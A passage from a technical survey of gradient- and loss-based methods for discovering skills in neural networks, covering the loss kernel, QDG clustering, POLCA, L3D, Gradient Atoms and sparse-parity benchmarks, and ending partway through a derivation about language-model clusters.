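Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, also compared examples by their losses, but needed only one trained network. They made many slightly altered copies of it and recorded each copy's loss on every example. If two examples depend on the same parameters, their losses should tend to rise and fall together across the copies. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between the losses of each pair of examples.

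The altered copies come from a random process that favours parameters $w$ close to the trained ones, $w^*$, and with a low total loss $L$:

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\beta L(w)}\, e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2}.$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two preferences.

This setup gives a clear prediction for two tasks, A and B, that use separate mechanisms. Suppose that the loss on every A example depends only on the parameters $w_A$, and the loss on every B example only on the remaining parameters $w_B$. The total loss is then a sum, $L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$, and the exponential turns the sum into a product. The squared distance from $w^*$ also splits into a part for $w_A$ and a part for $w_B$. The whole distribution is therefore a product,

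$$p(w) = p_A(w_A)\,p_B(w_B),$$

which means that $w_A$ and $w_B$ vary independently. A loss that depends only on $w_A$ then has zero covariance with a loss that depends only on $w_B$.

Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They used 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between an addition input and a division input were tightly concentrated around zero, while those between two inputs from the same task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the inputs showed one cluster for each task.

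They report no clustering score for this test. The closest result comes from measuring how much each example's average loss changed in the altered copies. A single axis through those changes separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The map also showed a small third cluster, containing the divisions of 0 by another number, which should make up about 52 of the 5,000 division inputs. The answer to these is always 0, so the network can solve them without learning to divide. Every other answer is just as common among the divisions, but only the zeros formed their own cluster, so a shared answer is probably not the whole explanation. Scoring against the two task labels would count this cluster as an error, although it may well describe the network better than the labels do.

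The loss kernel is closely related to QDG's similarities. For small changes $\delta$ to the parameters, the loss on an example changes by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is its gradient. If the changes are equally large in all directions, with variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of two losses is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(g\cdot\delta,\; g'\cdot\delta) = \sigma^2\, g\cdot g'.$$

Dividing by the standard deviations gives the cosine that QDG uses. The two methods differ because the loss kernel samples fewer changes in directions that steeply raise the total loss and captures effects that a linear approximation misses.

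For small changes, the loss kernel should therefore share QDG's problem with opposite answers. Adam and colleagues found a related effect in an image classifier, where noise in the output layer made the losses of all images with the same label move together. This effect let them recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network. In their maps of the images, they removed links between images with the same label.

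That finding also matters for the arithmetic test, because addition and division used separate vocabularies. Even the number 5 was a different token in each task. Each token has its own parameters where it enters the network, much as each control bit does in the parity network, so some separation between the tasks was built in. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much. Adam and colleagues also note that the near-zero covariances are consistent with the trained network using separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but that they don't know whether it does.

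### Two teachers with different styles

The highest score, an F1 of 98.7%, comes from *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. There were only two true groups, because the clusters were meant to recover whether DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B had written each solution to a set of mathematics problems. The researchers computed the gradient for each complete solution in a third, 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressed the gradients with a random projection and clustered them.

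*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) cites this score as evidence that gradient clustering recovers functional groupings. But the labels identified who wrote each solution. Two models can solve a problem by the same method and still differ in phrasing, layout and length. The gradient for a whole solution sums contributions from every token, including the stylistic ones.

Such differences are easy to detect without gradients. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a text classifier that identified with very high accuracy which model had written a response. Shuffling the words of each response hardly lowered the accuracy, so word choice alone identifies a model quite well. The Mode-Conditioning paper doesn't report a text-only baseline for distinguishing its two teachers, so we can't tell whether the gradients captured anything beyond style.

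The score is still useful for the paper's purpose, which was to train a model to imitate each style on request. Training on the clusters worked almost as well as training on the true teacher labels. The paper also includes a number puzzle whose solutions follow either depth-first or breadth-first search. Recovering the search algorithm from gradients would have been a better test of skill discovery, although the text of those solutions may also differ in obvious ways.

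### Seven clusters from four kinds of text

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (*GradientSpace*, 2025) mixed finance questions, children's stories, programming tasks and mathematics problems, with 3,000 examples from each source. They used gradients of LoRA parameters, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. These gradients have few enough entries to cluster without a random projection. They chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is safer here than for parity because the sources are equal in size.

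The method returned seven clusters, and these did not match the four sources. Sridharan and colleagues see this as a success, because they wanted to group examples by how the model learns from them. They list the typical words of each cluster:

- One has "stock", "market" and "tax", and another has "mom", "happy" and "Lily", so finance and stories each have a recognisable cluster.
- One combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", which suggests a mixture of programming and finance.
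- Two contain mathematics, one with formal notation and the other with words such as "matrix", "loop" and "array".

These mixed clusters could be shared skills or mistakes. The experiment can't show which, because the only known labels are the sources, and the researchers don't claim that the sources are skills. They also give no score for how well the clusters match the sources.

They trained a small classifier to assign each new input to a cluster from its text, without using gradients, and it was right 99.4% of the time. Comparing text embeddings with each cluster's average reached 95.1%, and comparing gradients reached 96.4%. The clusters therefore follow differences that are plainly visible in the text.

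This doesn't make the gradients redundant, because a classifier can learn a division that nobody would have found from the text alone. Models trained on the gradient clusters also did better than models trained on clusters of text embeddings (59.1% against 53.3% accuracy on the mixed data with the larger of two models). In a separate check on 500 pairs of sentences, text similarity predicted gradient similarity poorly. But none of this shows that the clusters correspond to separate mechanisms inside the model. Showing that requires examples that look alike but need different skills. Parity provides them, because inputs from all subtasks have the same distribution apart from the control bit.

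### Do gradient comparisons need shared inputs?

In the workshop paper *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that gradients reveal how two tasks are related only if the tasks share inputs. Parity subtasks share no inputs, because every input has exactly one control bit switched on, so the argument appears to rule out gradient comparisons on parity.

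Their tasks were to predict properties of molecules, such as different kinds of toxicity. They averaged the gradients over all molecules measured for a task and took the cosine between the averages of two tasks. They then checked whether tasks with similar gradients also had correlated measurements. To vary the overlap, they randomly removed molecules from each task:

| Share of molecules in common | Correlation between gradient similarity and measured similarity |
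| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng describe this as a sharp transition at about 30% and recommend an overlap of at least 40%. The drop between 40% and 30% is large, but each figure rests on at most 66 pairs of tasks, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The measured task similarity used as the reference also becomes less reliable as the overlap shrinks, because they could calculate it only from molecules the two tasks shared. They attribute about half of the decline to this. They tested only molecular data and expect the threshold to differ elsewhere.

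They also offer a proof that gradients contain no information about task relationships when the tasks share no samples. They argue that gradients computed on separate samples are independent once the model is fixed. That is true of the random variation from sampling, but not of the average gradients. Suppose two tasks predict the same property for different molecules drawn from the same collection. With enough molecules, both average gradients approach the same vector, and their cosine approaches 1. For two unrelated tasks, the averages generally approach different vectors. Comparing gradients is therefore informative even when the tasks share no molecules.

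The experimental decline may have a simpler cause. Late in training, the average gradients are small, so chance variation between molecules can dominate them. Tasks with more molecules in common share more of that variation.

The result is mostly irrelevant to parity because it concerns whether tasks are related, based on task averages, whereas QDG compares individual examples to test whether they use the same mechanism. Michaud and colleagues compared different inputs and found higher similarity within subtasks than between them.

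The concern raised in the paper is still reasonable. Two tasks' gradients may differ only because their inputs look different. This is a fairly serious concern for the arithmetic test with separate vocabularies and for the four text sources, but much less so for parity, where the task bits always come from the same distribution.

Parity allows a direct control, in which the experimenter combines the same string of task bits with different control bits. In the earlier formula, two inputs from different subtasks typically have an input factor of 26 out of 52, but with identical task bits it rises to 51 out of 52. The size of the cosine then depends almost entirely on how many active neurons the two subtasks share, provided the hidden-weight term dominates.

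### Two groups or five hundred

Next to parity, all of these tests look small:

| Test | True groups | Signal | Agreement with the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 5, equal | Losses during training | 61% accuracy |
| Adam and colleagues | 2, equal | Covariance of losses | Cross-task covariance near zero, no clustering score |
| *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* | 2 | Gradients | 98.7% F1 |
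| Sridharan and colleagues | 4, equal | LoRA gradients | No score |
| QDG on parity | 500, power law | Gradients | No score |

The earlier threshold for a group of $n$ examples to stand out from the noise, $n > \sigma^2\sqrt{N/d}$, gives a rough idea of how much the number of groups matters. Since the cosine within a group is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, it has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+n\sqrt{d/N}}.$$

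With 10,000 examples and noise spread over 1,000 dimensions, as in the simulation, this gives:

| Group | Examples | Cosine needed within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of two equal groups | 5,000 | 0.0006 |
| One of five equal groups | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Parity subtask at rank 10 | 137 | 0.02 |
| One of 500 equal groups | 20 | 0.14 |
| Parity subtask at rank 100 | 5.5 | 0.37 |

If the gradients of examples of the same skill had a cosine similarity of 0.1, two or five equal groups would be easy to find. In the parity sample, only the 30 or so most common of the 500 subtasks would be distinguishable from noise. A method could therefore score close to 100% with two teachers and still miss most of the parity subtasks, even with gradients of the same quality.

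The table also separates two difficulties that the parity experiment combines, the large number of subtasks and their unequal frequencies. Even if 500 groups were equal in size, each would have only 20 examples, and at a cosine of 0.1 none would stand out. The power law makes the common subtasks much easier to find than they would be in equal groups, and the rare ones much harder. An experimenter could measure the two effects separately on a single trained parity network, because the control bit lets them choose how many test inputs to draw from each subtask. They could start with equal numbers of inputs from two solved subtasks, increase the number of subtasks to five, 50 and several hundred, and then restore the power law.

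## Methods for examples that need several skills

In the labelled tests so far, each example had one correct group. QDG gives each example exactly one label, so it must get polygenic examples, which need several skills, wrong however good the gradients are. Several newer methods can assign an example to more than one skill.

### Between two clusters

Suppose a network uses separate parameters for two skills, A and B. Examples that need only A have the normalised gradient $u$, and examples that need only B have $v$, which is perpendicular to $u$. If an example needs both skills equally, its gradient is the sum of the two, which normalises to $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and is 45 degrees from both $u$ and $v$.

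Suppose 40 examples need only skill A, 40 need only skill B and 20 need both. The angular similarity is 0.5 between an A example and a B example, and 0.75 between a mixed example and either of these. The second eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns 1 to the A examples, −1 to the B examples and 0 to the mixed ones. With $k=2$, the cluster each mixed example joins depends on noise. With $k=3$, the mixed examples form their own cluster, so QDG counts three skills with 40, 40 and 20 uses instead of two skills with 60 uses each.

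Giving every combination its own cluster becomes impossible as the number of skills grows. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and 500 skills form 124,750, more than twelve times the number of examples in the parity sample. Skills can also contribute unequally. The gradient $3u+v$ is only 18 degrees from $u$, and if the proportions varied, the gradients would fill the arc between the two skills and leave no gap for a clustering method to find.

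Sparse decomposition describes each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary:

$$g_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j ,$$

where most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ are zero. K-means is the special case in which each example has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. If the dictionary contains $u$ and $v$, the mixed examples simply have two nonzero coefficients.

More than one dictionary can reproduce the gradients above, so the correct directions must still be identified from the data. For example, the pair $u$ and $u+v$ also works, since $v = (u+v) - u$. For the 100 examples, the correct dictionary needs $40+40+2\times20 = 120$ nonzero coefficients and the alternative needs $40+2\times40+20 = 140$, so the correct one is sparser. But if only 20 examples needed B alone and 40 needed both, the counts would be 140 and 120, and the sparser dictionary would be wrong.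 A skill is therefore hard to separate from a partner it nearly always occurs with, but easier to separate if it has many different partners, because no single combination is common.

### Parity tasks with combined skills

Multitask sparse parity can't test methods for examples that need several skills, because each input has only one subtask. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues extended it to compositional multitask sparse parity. Several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is then the joint parity of all the task bits in the selected subsets. No two subsets share a bit. Examples with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with several on are called composite.

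For instance, let the subsets be {1, 5, 9}, {2, 4, 7} and {3, 6, 8}, and take the input 110 101100110. The first two control bits are on. The task bits in the first subset are 1, 0, 0, with parity 1, and those in the second are 0, 1, 1, with parity 0. The joint parity is 1.

In an idealised network, the gradient of a composite example is exactly the kind of sum described above. Let $a$ be +1 if the first subset has parity 1 and −1 if it has parity 0, and define $b$ in the same way for the second subset. The joint parity is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, so the sign of the correct answer is $s=-ab$. Suppose the network computes $a$ and $b$ with separate parameters and combines them into the score $f=-c\,ab$, where $c$ is a positive constant. For the parameters that compute $a$ and $b$, the earlier formula $g=-sq\nabla f$ and the product rule give

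$$g = -qc\,ab\,(b\nabla a + a\nabla b) = -qc\,(a\nabla a + b\nabla b),$$

since $a^2=b^2=1$. The two terms have the same directions as the gradients of the matching atomic examples.

If $\nabla a$ and $\nabla b$ each keep roughly the same direction on all inputs, $u$ and $v$ respectively, the composite gradients for this pair fall into four groups, near $u+v$, $u-v$, $-u+v$ and $-u-v$. With six subtasks and all their pairs, a clustering method would have to find 12 atomic groups and 60 composite ones. A dictionary with positive and negative coefficients needs only six directions.

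Michaud and colleagues used the task to study how networks learn combined skills. They trained networks with two hidden layers on four atomic subtasks of four bits each and on their composite, the parity of all 16 bits. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the composite within two billion samples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite learned it, although they saw at least as many composite examples. This is probably because the atomic examples teach the network four parities that it can then combine, so it doesn't have to find all 16 bits at once.

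That explanation is probably incomplete. Networks with one hidden layer have no second layer to combine the parities from the first, but 19 of 40 also learned the composite, though more slowly. The atomic examples evidently help in some other way as well. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether language has such strong dependencies.

As the pruning tests showed, skills in these networks often share neurons. Michaud and colleagues also removed one neuron at a time from networks trained on two unrelated families of subtasks. Some neurons mattered for most subtasks, including subtasks from both families. Skills that share neurons can still have separate directions in parameter space, just as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) involve the same two parameters but are perpendicular.

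No published study appears to have run gradient clustering or any of the decomposition methods below on this task.

Minniti and colleagues built a stricter hierarchy, called hierarchical sparse parity, in which the order of combination matters. The subtasks form trees, and each subtask has its own pair of bits. A root's answer is the parity of its pair. Every other subtask's answer is the NAND of its own pair's parity and its parent's answer (0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise). The network receives the bits and a label for the subtask, but not the tree.

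Whether networks followed the hierarchy depended on how common the child subtasks were in the data. When the child subtasks were only 1.1 times as common as their parents, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 parent–child pairs across three runs. When they were five times as common, the networks learned the child first in 73 of the 96 pairs, probably because they had learned to compute the child's answer directly. So even on an artificial task, a label that lists two skills for an example may not match the skills the network uses.

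### Splitting loss changes by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) partly to deal with polygenic examples, which need several skills. POLCA keeps the clustering step but applies it to one direction in parameter space at a time.

As a network trains, its parameters move from $\theta_t$ at one checkpoint to $\theta_{t+1}$ at the next. Let $b$ be a direction of length one, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of example $x$ at the first checkpoint. To a first approximation, the movement along $b$ changes the loss on $x$ by

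$$\langle b, g_x\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

POLCA adds a correction for curvature. It sums these changes over training to give each example one curve per direction, then clusters the curves separately for each direction.

Suppose the parameters move 0.3 along $u$ and 0.1 along $v$. An example that needs only A has the gradient $-u$, so its loss falls by 0.3. A mixed example has the gradient $-u-v$, so its loss falls by 0.4, with 0.3 from $u$ and 0.1 from $v$. The total changes in loss differ, but the changes along $u$ are the same, so POLCA can cluster the mixed example with the A examples along $u$ and with the B examples along $v$.

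Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At regular intervals during training, the researchers add one such direction, perpendicular to those already chosen, and later drop any direction along which the average loss rose. They cluster the curves with HDBSCAN, a density-based method.

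POLCA was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 256 + 317 = 0573, predicting the tens digit takes two skills, adding the digits in the tens place and carrying the 1 from 6 + 7 = 13. The test covered 1,250 sums, each with four output digits.

Clustering whole loss curves largely separated the four digit positions but not the carries. The table gives the highest share of carries in any one cluster, and how well that cluster covered the skill:

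| What they clustered | Share of carries | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole loss curves | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0.617 |
| Loss changes by individual parameter | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.838 |

If the digits are uniformly random, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so the 0.514 for whole loss curves is close to chance. POLCA had an advantage because the researchers picked its best cluster from up to 50 directions, but that can't explain its 0.973. In a random cluster of 150 tokens, the smallest size they allowed, the share of carries would typically vary by only about four percentage points.

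The scores still somewhat overstate how well the method works. Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the clustering settings for the best results on this task, where they knew the answers. The recall also leaves out the tokens that HDBSCAN didn't assign to a cluster.

Random directions were nearly as good as the Hessian directions at isolating carries, so much of the benefit seems to come from splitting the loss along any set of directions. A good cluster along some direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction is a skill. The Hessian directions had a clearer advantage in detecting late learning. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the clusters along Hessian directions had their sharpest change, compared with 3.1% along random directions.

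Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and examined 12,600 tokens. Using whole loss curves, they found only one fairly simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns. With POLCA, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, meaning that one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the cluster at some position. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

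Along another direction, the loss curves of two clusters mirrored each other: when the model improved on one cluster, it got worse on the other by a smaller amount. One cluster contained noun phrases in apposition, which rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. QDG would treat such opposing gradients as evidence against a shared skill, but here the opposition is informative because the model has to tell the two constructions apart.

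The English clusters are harder to judge than the carries because Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple description, and they refined the final labels by hand. Part-of-speech labels also can't describe most of what a language model learns.

At these settings, POLCA would miss most of the planted skills in the original parity experiment. The minimum cluster size of 150 is 3% of the tokens in the addition test, and only five of the 500 parity subtasks each make up more than 3% of the data. Lowering the minimum would help, but more clusters would then form from noise.

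### Rebuilding gradients from a few directions

POLCA fixes its directions before processing individual examples. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) instead learns the directions that best reproduce the examples' gradients (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*).

L3D replaces the ordinary loss with the distance between the network's output on each example and its output on another example picked at random. The gradient of this distance shows which parameters would move the first output towards or away from the second. Computing the gradient doesn't require a correct answer, and the gradient doesn't vanish merely because the network is right.

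L3D then learns two linear maps. The first converts a gradient into one coefficient per direction, and the second converts the coefficients back into a gradient. Between the two maps, L3D sets all but the largest coefficients in a batch to zero. Training adjusts both maps to minimise the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients, divided by the length of the original.

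Chrisman and colleagues call each learned direction a subnetwork. They require it to have low rank, so its change to each weight matrix is a sum of a few products of one column and one row. This saves memory and reflects their expectation that a specialised mechanism is simpler than the whole network.

L3D's coefficients can be positive or negative, so two inputs with gradients near $u$ and $-u$ can use the same direction with opposite signs. This avoids the problem with opposite answers in parity. The researchers note that the sign of a learned direction has no meaning of its own.

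They tested L3D on four small networks with planted mechanisms, in which only a few inputs are active at a time:

| Planted task | Directions allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy five inputs through two hidden units | 5 | One direction per input, 19% error |
| Compute ten weighted sums of ten inputs | 10 | One direction per input, 6.4% error |
| Compute weighted sums of 30 inputs that are active in groups of five | 8 | All six groups found, two directions unused |
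| Square each of five inputs | 5 | One direction per input, 32% error |

For the ten weighted sums, Chrisman and colleagues also read the sums' weights off the recovered directions and compared them with the true weights. The $r^2$ was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This test is stricter than checking whether the right examples are grouped together, because it compares what each mechanism computes.

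The errors are a poor indicator of recovery, since every input had its own direction in both networks. The researchers attribute the 19% error in the copying task to interference when several inputs are active in the same example, because the hidden layer is too small to keep them apart. The 32% error for squaring probably comes largely from their fixed setting of keeping the top 10% of the coefficients, which with five directions is only half a direction per example.

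Moving a network's parameters along one recovered direction mainly changed its outputs on the matching inputs, even in the squaring network. Very large moves also changed its outputs on other inputs. At least in networks this small, the directions had roughly the local effects expected of separate mechanisms.

Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. They allowed 100 directions, and the reconstruction error was 40%, which leaves 16% of the gradients' squared length unexplained. Many directions were easy to describe. One mattered most for predicting "you" after "Thank", another for predicting "a" after "Once upon", and a third for choosing the second character's name after "Lily and".

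There were no planted skills to compare these with, and the researchers call the results primarily qualitative. Low error doesn't guarantee meaningful directions. A block of an image classifier had a lower error, 23%, but many of its directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never used.

*Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023) proposed a decomposition that lets examples share components. It represents each example by a matrix of products of gradient entries, and writes that matrix as a sum of components with non-negative coefficients. The gradients $g$ and $-g$ give the same matrix $gg^\top$, which removes the sign problem. Examples that need several skills are still difficult, because the matrix for a gradient $u+v$ contains the cross terms $uv^\top+vu^\top$, which no combination of $uu^\top$ and $vv^\top$ can reproduce.

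### Atoms that change behavior

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser applied sparse decomposition to whole documents. The language model Gemma-3 4B was fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Rosser computed one gradient per pair over 2.2 million LoRA parameters and compressed it to 6,800 numbers, rescaling the directions so that those with high curvature didn't dominate. Rosser then used a standard dictionary-learning program to express each normalised gradient as a sparse sum of 500 directions, called atoms.

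Rosser scored each atom by its coherence, the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 below 0.1.

An atom can have a low coherence score and still be a real skill. Coherence compares whole gradients, so an atom that contributes a small part to many different kinds of document would score badly. A decomposition is supposed to find such shared parts. The high-scoring atoms mostly correspond to fairly uniform tasks that ordinary clustering might also have found, but Rosser doesn't compare the decomposition with clustering.

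The dictionary also contained several atoms for what look like the same skills. Grammar correction appeared three times in the 50 most coherent atoms and code generation five times. These atoms could represent narrower skills or arbitrary divisions, which are hard to tell apart without planted labels.

Rosser therefore tested some atoms by changing the model. Adding an atom to the parameters, or subtracting it, should make the corresponding behavior more or less common. For each of five atoms, Rosser tried five strengths in both directions and counted how often the behavior appeared in answers to 100 questions:

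| Behavior | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom affects the format, although its coherence is low. The smaller increases are less convincing, because each is the best of ten settings and a percentage from 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. The decreases are ambiguous because a damaged model also stops writing lists, and Rosser found that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the decrease comes from general damage, but Rosser reports no such comparison.

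Successful steering also does not show that a method has recovered individual skills, because a direction that mixes two skills could still strongly change one of them. For a planted task, one would want to know whether steering with an atom changes only its own subtask.

### Following credit through training

Minniti and colleagues looked for overlapping skills in the history of training instead of in the directions of gradients. Their method measures how much each training step helps each prediction. As shown earlier, this is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the prediction's gradient and the average gradient over the training set. They call the result the prediction's priority at that step.

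For each layer, this gives a table $P$ with one row per prediction $e$ and one column per interval between checkpoints $t$. The method approximates the table as

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t),$$

where $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses factor $q$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the factor's credit over time, which can't be negative. A prediction can use several factors, but every prediction that uses a factor gets the same credit from it at each time. This follows the quantization hypothesis closely, since a prediction either needs a quantum or doesn't.

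Within a layer, the factors can be separated only by timing. If a network learns two skills at the same time, so that $\rho_A(t)$ and $\rho_B(t)$ are the same curve, the sum becomes $(a_A(e)+a_B(e))\,\rho_A(t)$, and nothing in the table distinguishes A from B. L3D could still separate them if the skills used different parameters.

Minniti and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that converts numerals to English number names, such as 346 to "three hundred forty six", a task whose structure is well understood. They trained the network on only 300 numbers with up to six digits. The algorithm added one factor at a time and stopped when the next would explain less than 3% of the variation in its layer's credit. This gave 13 factors over three layers.

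The 13 factors explained 53%, 53% and 45% of the squared credit in the three layers. A singular value decomposition with the same number of factors, which gives the best possible fit when all values can vary freely, explained 75% to 79%. Much of the gap arises because the factors are restricted to yes-or-no membership and non-negative credit. About a fifth of all credit was negative, meaning that a step made a prediction worse, and the factors can't represent this.

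The researchers then built a second network from the factors and trained it to imitate the original. Each factor became a gate that switches three small output units on or off, for 39 units in all. When both networks were given the correct preceding words, the second network's next word matched the original's 84.7% of the time. Small disagreements add up over a name, so on its own the second network produced 45.7% of the number names without error, compared with 70.3% for the original.

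On average, 4.66 of the 13 gates were open for each word. A method that assigned one label per prediction would have needed a separate cluster for every combination of open gates that occurred.

To interpret the parts, Minniti and colleagues wrote a list of properties, such as the position of a word or whether the number has hundreds. For each part, they chose the best description using one or two of these properties on one set of examples, then scored it on another. Of the 39 output units, 23 had an F1 above 0.7, but that score counts only cases where the unit's gate was open, which makes the task easier. Only six of the 13 factors, which are the candidate quanta, reached 0.7.

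Some descriptions also seem arbitrary. The best description of one factor was "emit value or 5-digit input", with an F1 of 0.57. That factor may be a mixture of skills or a skill that isn't on the list. No single unit clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, where the original network made many of its errors. The method recovered recognisable parts of the procedure, but not a clean list of the skills a person would use.

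The researchers have applied the method to only one training run of this task and have not applied it to their own parity hierarchy, where they know every component.

### Assumptions and settings

All of these methods allow overlap, but they define a skill differently, and none of them is free of choices like the cluster count:

| Method | What it assumes about a skill | What the user chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
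| QDG, Michaud and colleagues | Each example uses only one | Cluster count, loss cutoff |
| POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues | Examples that share it improve at similar times along a fixed direction | Directions, checkpoint spacing, minimum cluster size |
| L3D, Chrisman and colleagues | It is a low-rank direction, and each gradient needs only a few | Number and rank of directions, share of coefficients kept |
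| Gradient Atoms, Rosser | It is a direction, and each document needs only a few | Number of atoms, sparsity penalty, amount of compression |
| Credit factors, Minniti and colleagues | It is fully on or off, with its own timing in a layer | Stopping threshold, checkpoint spacing |

The number of directions in L3D seems to matter less than the number of clusters in clustering, at least in small tests. When Chrisman and colleagues gave L3D only three directions for the five squared inputs, it found three of the inputs correctly and missed two, whereas clustering would have merged some. With 10 or 15 directions, L3D still found the individual inputs and left some directions unused. In the network with grouped inputs, a few spare directions helped, because training often got stuck without them.

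The required sparsity is harder to set. In Rosser's experiment, a penalty of 0.1 gave atoms with about 100 documents each. At 0.01, a typical atom covered about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents, and at 1.0 every coefficient was zero. L3D's usual 10% would be far too high for the original parity task, where each example should need one direction out of 500, or 0.2%. Minniti and colleagues don't fix the number of factors, but lowering their threshold from 3% to 1% raised the number from 13 to 22, so the user still decides how finely to divide skills.

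Compositional multitask sparse parity would be a good task for comparing the methods. An experimenter could train a network on atomic examples and pairs, then learn the directions from all the atomic examples but only some of the pairs. A successful decomposition should describe each pair that was left out with the directions of its two subtasks, whereas clustering would have no group for that pair. The experimenter would also have to check that the network combines the two parities instead of computing the joint parity directly, for example by disabling parts of the network.

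## What the method finds in language models

Text has no control bit to identify the skill each sample uses, so when Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to language models in 2023, they could read the clusters and measure their sizes but had no labels to compare them with.

They mainly studied the smallest Pythia model, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a text collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, legal documents and code. They took 10,000 tokens from the collection's test set and grouped them into 400 clusters, an average of 25 tokens each.

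### The clusters

Many but not all clusters showed a coherent behavior. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence. The correct tokens in that cluster differ, because each is the next number in its own list, so a shared output can't explain the grouping. In most other clusters, every example has the same correct token. After reading them, Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model usually predicted that token for one coherent reason.

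They don't report how many clusters are coherent or give a rule for judging coherence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites the same experiment and states that the discovered quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills. Without a count, we can't tell which description is more accurate.

Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained only on children's stories, again with 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters. Many clusters contained tokens that complete stock phrases, such as "time" after "Once upon a". Others contained commas after an opening like "A few moments later", or quotation marks that begin a character's reply. One cluster contained nouns that the story had already mentioned. In one story, a boy named Tim gets his wagon back, and the model predicts "wagon" after "He put his". As with the numbered sequences, the predicted tokens differ, but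 the model predicts them for a similar reason.

### What the filters remove

The loss cutoff determines which kinds of predictions are sampled. For Pythia, the model had to give the correct token a probability above about 90%. Few tokens in ordinary prose are that predictable for a small model, and those that are tend to complete a fixed phrase, a format or a word that has already begun. The cutoff for TinyStories was 1 bit, or a probability above 50%, so its sample can include less predictable tokens. The two sets of clusters therefore come from different filters as well as different models and texts.

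Michaud and colleagues used a second filter to remove tokens that could be predicted by copying. They dropped a token from the Pythia sample if it completed a three-token sequence that had already appeared in the context. For example, if a text mentioned "New York City" twice, the second "City" was dropped. They did this because such tokens are very common and because QDG had trouble putting them in the same cluster in early experiments.

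The second reason is a small negative result: the method has difficulty with copying. Michaud and colleagues mention this only in passing and give no numbers. Copying is among the best-understood abilities of language models, and researchers have traced it to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next. A simple rule also identifies many examples of copying, so it is about as close to a planted skill as natural text offers, and a method for finding skills should do well on it.

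The third filter left out the gradients of the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, but this can't fully prevent the clusters from reflecting the tokens themselves.

### Same token or same skill

The gradient of a language model's loss starts at the output, from an error vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. If the model gives the correct token $y$ a probability of $p$, this vector is $(1-p)$ times

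$$e = r - u_y .$$

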